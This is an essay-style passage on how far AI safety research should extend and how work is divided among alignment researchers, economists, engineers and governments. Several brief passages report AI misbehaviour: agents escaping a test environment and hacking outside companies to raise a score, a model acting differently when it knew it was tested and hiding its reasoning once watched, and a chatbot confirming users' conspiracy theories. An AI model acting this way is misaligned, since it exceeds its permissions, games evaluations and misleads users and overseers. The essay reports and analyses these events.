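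A loose definition of safety also causes other problems. According to Fearnley and Habli, boundaries between fields help people assign responsibility, choose methods and organise research. Without them, it becomes unclear what a safety test should measure, and a company may present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, which some researchers call safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli also think a broad definition has benefits, because assessors who think broadly notice how risks combine. And when "safety" could mean many things, a developer writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, has to specify which harms it has considered and for whom. Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether the broader definition is good overall, but warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word will stop being useful in practice.

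### Admitting psychological harm

Fearnley and colleagues propose a compromise of adding only psychological harm to physical harm. Their precedent is social media regulation. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and in 2024 Australia passed a law banning children under 16 from social media. Researchers also have better tools for measuring distress than for measuring damage to democracy. The laws they studied do not define psychological harm precisely, so Fearnley and colleagues define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This includes even passing frustration, but a system that causes some distress can still count as safe if the risk is acceptable.

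They demonstrate the idea with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of safety engineering. The engineer writes the event she wants to prevent in the middle of a page, its causes on the left with a measure to block each one, and its consequences on the right with measures to soften them. In their example, the event is a chatbot's abusive reply. Poor monitoring by the developer is a cause, and testing the chatbot with hostile prompts can help block the event. Psychological harm is a consequence, and limiting how much people can use the chatbot may soften it.

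The same diagram can handle the impatient user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who stays on a platform long after she would like to have left. The compromise clearly covers cases like hers, because Fearnley and colleagues count manipulation to increase engagement as a source of psychological harm. One of their examples is a system that nudges someone through a long series of videos, which she keeps watching because she feels she has already invested too much time to stop. A system trained to lengthen visits would go on the left of the diagram, and Fearnley and colleagues suggest prioritizing measures of psychological safety over engagement.

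The fit is imperfect because their definition depends on suffering. Some of the people whose conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed were pleased with the conversation and still believed the theories, so an assessor looking for distress would find none. Fearnley and colleagues do mention "cognitive atrophy" among the harms that assessors could study, so a determined assessor might count a loss of judgement as well. But an assessor who looked only for distress would miss the same users whom ratings already miss, those who are harmed and content.

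Competition between firms falls outside the compromise. Suppose an engineer writes in the middle of the page, "Every developer cuts its safety testing to keep up with the others." Each company makes that decision because of what its rivals do. Blocking it would take a law or agreement that binds them all, which no company's engineers can put in place. Fearnley and colleagues leave social, political and economic harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI. The case of the plant manager who postpones maintenance to protect her bonus would go there too, unless the machines are likely to injure someone. But ethical AI, as they describe it, is a category of harms, and putting a problem in it does not give anyone the job of solving it.

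### When each party expects another to act

A shared term can hide a problem that no field owns. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different communities to work together without agreeing on a definition. He contrasts the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which associates safety with independent audits and protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill mainly concerned with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang values this looseness because it keeps the meaning of safety open to political argument instead of letting one community settle it for everyone. He does not discuss the risk that, when economists and alignment researchers both say somebody should work on "AI safety", each group will assume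 that the other's version covers short-sighted companies.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it (*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, 1980). *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends the analysis to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters caused by large organisations. Punishing individuals may penalise people who could not have prevented the disaster, but punishing only the organisation treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

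Thompson pays particular attention to the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will." If it excuses one official, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause comes close to this excuse. But the company also claimed that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, which is a prediction about consequences and may be true. Thompson argues that even officials who could not choose their options are still responsible for what they did with them. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, for example, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot safely wait alone is still responsible for how hard it presses for rules that would let everyone wait.

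Thompson mostly writes about blame after the event, but the same reasoning discourages people from starting work on a problem, because they can tell themselves that someone else will deal with it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several groups each value having a problem dealt with at 100, and the burden of dealing with it is 20 on the same scale. Each group would do the work if it were sure that no other would, but would prefer another group to do it. If the groups cannot consult one another and all reason alike, each will hold back just often enough that the chance of all the others holding back is 20 per cent, which makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Adding groups then makes it more likely that none acts. With two groups, each holds back 20 per cent of the time, and the problem goes unattended in 4 per cent of cases. With five, each holds back about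 67 per cent of the time, and the problem goes unattended in 13 per cent of cases. With twenty, it goes unattended in 18 per cent.

Members of real groups can talk to each other, which should help, and some care about a problem much more than others. But the example shows why asking everyone to take short-termism more seriously may achieve little. Thompson proposes naming particular people or bodies as overseers, and blaming them if they fail to correct a fault in an organisation's structure. He wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict, since people learn most about an organisation from inside it. Alignment researchers at an AI company understand its models but depend on the company for their salaries, while an outside economist is independent but cannot see the data. Thompson notes the irony that his solution to the problem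 of many hands requires "creating more hands", though with precisely defined duties. His proposal suggests appointing a new owner for a problem that nobody owns, which may work better than widening the task of an existing field.

### The case for a wider field

Others would rather widen AI safety itself. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the *Blueprint*, argue that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate. They think only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build and use it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. They were writing as Britain prepared its summit and put £100 million into a new taskforce, and they observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the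 teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. They argue that organisations use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe includes reducing those risks.

This claim about what principals want fits the evidence from the police departments and the lender better than a purely technical account. It leaves open whether alignment researchers should study power and profit themselves or work with people who already do. Lazar later spoke in favour of combining the two kinds of knowledge. In November 2023 he helped to organise a two-day workshop at Stanford for researchers in AI safety and in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, 2024). According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted it, Lazar wanted to combine deep technical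 work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power. He and other participants planned more events to build a subfield of sociotechnical AI safety.

Some alignment researchers have since moved in the same direction. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) propose research areas that extend AI safety work to the wider systems in which people use AI. Their co-authors include David Krueger, who described the "ditch of danger", and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute. They acknowledge that disagreements over priorities have caused conflict between the groups they want to bring together, but find that the groups' hopes for AI overlap considerably.

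A subfield may avoid the worst of scope creep if it develops its own methods and tests of success. It would then be more like Thompson's new hands than an overloaded OSHA. The risk is that it only gives people from both sides a place to meet. An agenda and a workshop are early steps, and we can't yet judge from them whether the subfield can answer questions that the older fields could not.

### Who may say what is in someone's long-term interest

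Even a field with excellent methods might lack the authority to use them. If alignment researchers train systems to protect a manager's long-term interest, somebody has to decide what that interest is, and nobody elected the researchers or hired them to advise her. This problem is smallest for physical harm, because almost everyone agrees that a broken leg is bad. Fearnley and colleagues cite that agreement as one reason safety engineers have concentrated on physical harm. People agree less about how much time online is too much, and still less about how a company should weigh this year's profits against the next decade's.

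Suspicion about motives makes this worse. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive quoted in Semafor, thinks that people concerned with diversity benefit from confusing their aims with preventing human extinction. Wang suspects that talk of catastrophic risk can serve commercial and political interests. The definition of harm also determines whose problems come first. Wang recalls that at the 2023 summit Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether explicit deepfakes were not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner was using them to threaten her.

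If researchers built only what the public or its representatives demand, they would sometimes be meeting unjust demands, as Daniel Filan objected to Critch. He had in mind rules that favour established companies, and rules made by people who know little about an activity and have no interest in allowing its legitimate forms. He thought most people would recognise the second kind in either the abortion laws of many conservative American states or the gun laws of many liberal ones. He was drawing on the idea that democracies often choose poor policies because it isn't worth an individual voter's time to learn the facts, though he admitted that he had not read the books he took it from. Filan also rejected the idea that regulation means humanity taking control of companies that had been out of control. A company's board already answers to some people for some purposes, and a regulator answers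 to others, so the useful question is whether the change of control is an improvement.

Filan made an exception for dangers to human survival. He expected that giving more people a say over AI companies would help there, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge the danger more soberly than a company's own staff. The exception does not cover ordinary short-termism, because people who all want to avoid extinction may still disagree about whether a company should give up a tenth of this year's profit for a better reputation in five years. Giving more of them a say would not settle that disagreement, and many voters are impatient themselves.

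Critch, who shared Filan's conclusion about legitimate demands, valued work on fairness because people fight less when things are fairer. He did not much mind that researchers had yet to find the best definition of fairness, and cared far more that technical AI researchers were thinking about it at all. For work on short-termism, his point suggests that a rule letting people see what a system is doing to them, and object, may be worth having even if nobody agrees on what their true interests are.

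Researchers can also use Ballantyne's conditional claims to avoid claiming authority they lack. They can report that users of one version of an assistant were more likely, three months later, to regret a decision it had encouraged, without saying how much regret is too much. Sharma and colleagues partly did this when they asked whether conversations led users to act against the users' own values. Somebody still has to choose what to measure, and a team that counts regret but ignores time saved has already made a value judgment. Publishing the choice lets others dispute it, which they can't do if it is hidden in a reward signal.

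### Three questions about a proposed extension

These arguments suggest three questions to ask before a field takes on a new kind of problem:

1. Does the field have methods for working on it?
2. Could the field tell success from failure?
3. Does a better owner exist, and is that owner acting?

The first two questions come from Fearnley and colleagues' objections, and the missing agency in the OSHA comparison shows why the third matters. The third has to be answered from an owner's record, not its title, because in Thompson's cases there was usually an official who should have acted. If the answers to the first two are yes and the answer to the third is no, the field has a good claim to the work. If either of the first two answers is no, the lack of another owner does not make the field competent, but it is a reason to warn people or help create an owner.

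One proposal is that alignment researchers should find out whether an assistant's agreeable answers leave users worse off months later. They can already train two versions of an assistant that differ only in how readily they agree with the user, but they would have to borrow long-term survey methods from psychologists or economists. In many cases they could tell success from failure by asking users whether they stood by their decisions, and by checking beliefs against known facts where users were content but deceived. Psychologists already run experiments on flattery, but they cannot change how a company trains its models or see most of its data. Companies can do both, but they have little commercial reason to look for harm that their customers do not notice. Alignment research can therefore reasonably extend to this question, as long as researchers leave it to users and the public to decide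 how much dependence is acceptable.

Governments are better suited than alignment researchers to stop AI companies from cutting safety tests short to keep up with each other, because only governments can bind every company at once. Alignment researchers should take on one part of the problem, which is building tests that show whether a company has kept an agreement. They have no methods for getting the companies to agree, and they couldn't easily tell whether they had succeeded. If no company rushed a release for a year, the agreement might have worked, or the companies might have had nothing ready. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly. Their slowness makes the problem more urgent, but researchers still can't pass laws. A slow government needs pressure from voters, companies and experts, and alignment researchers can join them as citizens with relevant knowledge.

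## Ways of dividing the work

Engineers in other fields have already had to decide what to do when the owner of a machine wants the wrong thing. Computer security researchers and industrial safety engineers first looked for faults in equipment, then came to think that many failures started with the people who paid for it. The security researchers recruited economists, and the safety engineers extended their own methods to cover managers.

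### How computer security recruited economists

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how banks in different countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Because banks in those three countries could leave customers to bear the losses, they grew careless until epidemics of fraud alarmed them. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

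Anderson explained much bad software in the same way. The first company to win customers often kept them, so it made sense to sell a product early and fix it later. Security consultants complained about clients who wanted only as much protection as could be added to a product in one week for $10,000. He thought these clients were often acting rationally, and if so, better advice would have changed few minds.

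In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled that the economist Hal Varian helped him with the puzzle about the banks in May 2000. Varian suggested that British banks suffered from moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others bear the cost. In June 2002 the two held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, for which they sought out people who had been writing about the subject in isolation. By 2006 the field was growing fast, and its members considered incentives nearly as important as technical design (Anderson and Moore, 2006, *The Economics of Information Security*).

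The joint field gave governments arguments and figures. In 2008 Anderson and three colleagues advised the EU's network security agency that companies should have to tell people whose data they lose, and the European Commission later put such a rule into its draft data protection law. Writing to five million customers is expensive enough to interest insurers, so the rule also gives companies a financial reason to protect data. Researchers in the field also studied Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that the criminals cost other people about a hundred dollars for every dollar they took home, and that governments should put more effort into arresting them.

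The evidence did little to change how the money was spent. Britain set aside an extra £650 million for cyber-security from 2011 to 2015, and the police got £20 million of it. Anderson blamed the lobbying power of firms that sell spam filters. In 2001 he had already predicted that businesses and governments would probably create two perverse incentives for every one that regulators removed.

AI researchers can copy this example most easily for harms that happen often and leave a record. Banks count their fraud losses every year, and Anderson could compare countries that had different rules for the same machines. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, most of them in the United States, and nobody can compare countries to estimate the risk of extinction from a reckless release. AI companies also hold most of the records of what their users do. The security researchers took about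 twelve years to get from the dinner in 2000 to the Commission's draft, a long time in AI, where the leading companies are often only months apart.

### How safety engineers reached the managers

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that organisations under competitive pressure drift towards accidents. Managers push for lower costs, workers try to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of what is safe, which people often notice only after crossing it. One of his cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship and the harbour, planned the timetable and managed the cargo had each tried to do their own job efficiently, and none could easily see how their decisions combined.

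Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a method on similar ideas. She treats safety as a problem of control and draws the whole chain of controllers, from lawmakers and regulators through a company's managers to the operator and the machine. At each link, the analyst works out what the controller has to prevent, what information comes back, and how control could fail. The diagram would show a missing link, for instance if a manager could cut maintenance without anyone above her finding out. The method let safety engineers study cost pressure themselves. The York researchers who want AI safety to stay narrow doubt that engineers can measure damage to whole societies, but pressure on one organisation that runs dangerous equipment is much easier to study.

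Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues for applying this tradition to AI in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. Companies try to make the model itself more reliable, but a reliable model can still do harm through the way people and other systems use it. Software also becomes unsafe when it is so complicated that nobody knows what it should and should not do, and so nobody can sign off on it, a problem safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, and Dobbe considers the phrase "safe frontier model" a contradiction in terms.

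His tradition has not stopped owners from being dishonest. AlgoSoc cites the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanuts under a certification scheme. When tests found salmonella, the chief executive ordered new tests until one came back negative. Nine people died, and in 2015 he received a 28-year prison sentence. A better diagram of the company would not have stopped him, because he already knew about the danger.

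The comparison with AI also has a technical weakness. A ferry has a definite job, so engineers can list what must never happen to it, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of jobs its makers never considered. AlgoSoc went further and denied that the real risks had anything to do with how capable the models are. That is hard to maintain after what OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Less capable agents could not have done this. But OpenAI had also chosen to run them behind barriers that failed, and a Leveson-style analysis would cover that decision too.

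### Strict separation

Under strict separation, alignment researchers get AI systems to do what principals want, and other people work on what principals want. Google DeepMind, whose technical programme leaves structural risks to others, comes close to defending this division. Christiano supports it only partly, because he also rated work on institutions very highly.

Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers is a recent example of alignment research done separately from governance, since nobody involved had to consider what an owner might ask the repaired models to do.

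Separation works less well when one side needs something that only the other can supply. For example, engineers who have never spoken to a liability lawyer are unlikely to estimate a risk in a form that a court or an insurer could use. The British banks presumably employed competent engineers too, but they had little reason to ask for safer cash machines while customers bore the losses. The remedy was a change in the law on disputed withdrawals, and an engineer could help by pointing out the effect of the existing law.

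### Technical work that makes regulation feasible

Andrew Critch wants researchers to keep doing technical work but to choose problems by asking what the public will soon insist on. He calls this pressure governance demand. It concerns effects on society, such as unfairness, damage to civic life or human extinction, whereas consumer demand comes from customers who pay for systems that serve them. In 2020 he cited Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he saw as a response to pressure from the company's employees and the surrounding society.

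Critch asks researchers to anticipate demands that will arise in the next 10 to 30 years, and to legitimise them by publishing methods that show engineers could meet them. This matters because lawmakers rarely require something that looks impossible. A company can also legitimise a demand by meeting it, even when its rivals say that nobody can. Suppose people begin to insist that AI systems warn managers when a short-term target will cause problems later. If a reliable method is ten years of research away, companies can easily call the demand unrealistic, whether or not they believe it. That will be harder if the method is a year away or already published. Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because a false claim of feasibility would damage trust in later ones.

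Outside evaluators provide a current example. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks on similar terms. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for a law or for its rivals. By late November, Amodei reported that the work had begun and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the industry, recommended similar steps.

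The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits OpenAI with the same commitment, but he thinks neither company has fully kept it. Both let evaluators in but don't show them everything employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk reports will have "teeth", since a company could meet the rules while revealing little.

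Measurements may change nothing if there is no rule for acting on them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra. The testers found that it could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. By her account, they told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The testers had done their part by reporting a useful result, but no regulator had decided beforehand that such a result should delay a release.

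A careful AI company could also lose out if customers cannot see its care. Anderson described a similar problem with security products, using an example from the economist George Akerlof. Sellers offer 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, buyers notice that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. An independent evaluation would help customers see how careful an AI company is.

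The evaluator's independence depends on who pays. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the security products it relied on. Later European and international schemes let the vendor pay, and vendors looked for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the international scheme and found all the results unsatisfactory. The economist Ben Edelman later showed that websites with a privacy certificate were more likely than others to invade their visitors' privacy. If AI companies choose and pay their evaluators, they may also be tempted to look for lenient ones.

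Even an honest, well-funded evaluator will miss particular faults. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one of them. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only 1 per cent. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, apparently a slip, and the lower figures strengthen his argument.) The same holds for an AI audit if the system has very many rare faults and testers find them at random. A legislator can learn from Critch's programme which tests are possible, but one who knows Anderson's arithmetic would not rely on tests alone.

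### A joint field

A joint field has its own methods and trains people in more than one subject. Joint fields in AI are new. Technical AI governance covers technical work that helps people govern AI, such as checking how much computing power a company used to train a model. The 2025 proposal *Full-Stack Alignment* is more ambitious, because it treats AI systems and the institutions around them as one problem. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds economists, including Bergemann, Koh and Morris, who took the designer's wishes as given. Researchers who combine two disciplines can still overlook short-sighted principals if neither discipline studies them.

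The best argument for a joint field is that some questions need both kinds of knowledge. One is whether an American slowdown would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. They can, for example, train on the outputs of American models or copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back every new model for six more months before release, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

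An engineer can estimate how much a developer learns from a rival's model, but someone else has to work out what customers, investors and governments would do during a delay. ChinaTalk's figures are rough, and its author admits that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like. Holding back a finished model would give people time to test it but would not slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Even so, an alignment researcher or an economist working alone would probably have stopped at the common guess that China would catch up.

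A joint field also takes years to develop. Anderson had about 17 listeners at the December 2001 conference that published his paper. By 2012 the workshop that he and Varian had started drew more than 100 people and had led to a separate meeting for engineers and psychologists. Security economics grew partly because it kept admitting new subjects that proved useful. If AI researchers start such a field today, it may mature only after the decisions they hope to influence have been made.

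### Alignment researchers as advocates

Researchers can also use their standing to ask governments for rules they can't write themselves. A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Prominent alignment researchers signed, among them Jan Leike of Anthropic, Summer Yue of Meta and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. So did leaders of the competing companies, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

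The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the engineering methods and rules needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want one. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

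The signatories addressed only one of the five causes of short-sighted orders, competition. They did not discuss how companies pay their managers or what happens to users who grow dependent on a chatbot, which was probably wise for a letter that so many rivals had to accept. Even so, the signatories disagreed widely in their personal comments, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

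Company leaders responded quickly. OpenAI endorsed the idea and offered to contribute to government-led work, in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. Nobody can tell how much of this was due to the letter, because the escape of his company's agents had also shaken Altman.

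Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published more detailed but tentative proposals on 5 August in *How to pace the US frontier*, after what they described as most of a week's work. They suggested starting with American rules and extending them abroad later, partly because the American rules would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate.

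Amodei's September essay linked to the employees' letter and added coordination among democratic countries, and then worldwide, to his plan for evaluators. He explained why he now supported a slowdown, which he had thought in 2023 made little sense. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use it well.

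The White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls well short of the international effort the signatories had in mind. On 30 November Amodei published principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Congressman Greg Casar thought this didn't go far enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

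Any binding AI law would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the 2026 elections, and that President Trump opposes binding AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects more success with narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections.

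Advocacy by insiders is open to suspicion because they have a financial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same suspicion applies to employees, whose salaries and shares depend on the companies they want governments to restrain. Their testimony is most valuable on matters that outsiders cannot observe, such as how much of the research AI already does. They have no special training in how governments should write the rules.

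### Who should lead on each cause

No single arrangement suits all five causes, because they need different tools. In the table, "contested" means that people have serious reasons to disagree about who should lead.

| Cause | Who should lead | Who should help | What passes between them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Alignment researchers | Psychologists and behavioural economists | Surveys of later regret one way, changed training signals the other | Contested |
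| Short-term pay | Economists and company boards | Engineers who build the AI system | Records of what the system forecast, and a rule on deferred pay | Broadly agreed |
| Externalities | Lawyers and economists | Alignment researchers | Estimates of the chance of harm, and a charge or liability rule | Broadly agreed |
| Ignorance | Specialists in the activity, such as education researchers | Alignment researchers at AI companies | Records of use one way, long-term measurements the other | Contested |
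| Competition | Governments, with competition lawyers and diplomats | Alignment researchers and security engineers | Audit tools, and a rule that binds every company | Contested |

Alignment researchers should lead on impatience where it affects AI systems through training, because they can change how a model learns from users' ratings. The question of whether agreeable answers harm users also passes the three-question test for extending a field. Psychologists and behavioural economists have studied impatience for much longer. At the first security workshop in 2002, Alessandro Acquisti showed how people's failure to foresee predictable harm could make a market in personal data fail. The row is contested because lawmakers can restrict a product instead. Australia, for example, banned children from social media without waiting for anyone to retrain a recommendation system. A ban can work even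 when a company does not want its researchers to succeed, but it also takes the product away from people who use it sensibly.

Economists and boards have the right tools to fix pay that rewards short-term results, and few alignment researchers would claim the job. Anderson's experience suggests that economists and boards will still need help. In the 1990s many companies gave stock options to more and more employees, which should have made them care about the firm's future, but this did not seem to make security managers prudent. They still bought products they knew to be poor from well-known suppliers, because nobody would fire them for it. Anderson did not know whether the managers lacked information about the threats or whether the job attracted the wrong people. If they lacked information, a record of the AI system's forecasts would help.

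The case for giving work to lawyers and economists is strongest for externalities. For example, criminals can take over thousands of private computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. The economist Hal Varian thought that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop those computers attacking Amazon. He proposed charging the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, because they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. Legislators dealing with AI also have to choose whom to charge, and the company that deploys a sales system may be better placed to prevent harm than the developer who trained the model. Engineers can advise on that choice by explaining what each party can see and change. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, while others think liability is enough, but neither side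 disputes that lawyers should write the rule.

Ignorance is harder to assign. The head teacher who judges an AI tutor by end-of-unit tests needs someone to test the pupils two years later, and education researchers know how to do that. A debate about software security shows how useful such measurement can be. In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that modern programs contain so many faults that publishing them does not improve the software enough to justify the extra attacks. Rahul Telang replied that companies would not repair faults at all unless someone published them. Andy Ozment then found from data on bug reports that software did improve with age, which supported responsible disclosure. Anderson and Moore also listed the need for better measures of risk among their field's challenges. Who should do the measuring is contested because AI companies hold the records of use, so their own researchers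 could often work faster than outsiders. But a company that studies its own tutor has a reason to stop measuring when the results look good.

Governments should lead on competition because they can bind every company at once, and the signatories of the July letter asked them for help for much the same reason. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Starting with the companies would be faster, and their experience could show lawmakers what works. But Karpf's objection applies fully to this approach, and rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, November 2026) advises companies on that risk. Amodei also accepts that some useful forms of coordination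 are legally difficult and will need government support. Alignment researchers can start work now on the tests for such an agreement, since governments will need them whether or not the first version is voluntary.
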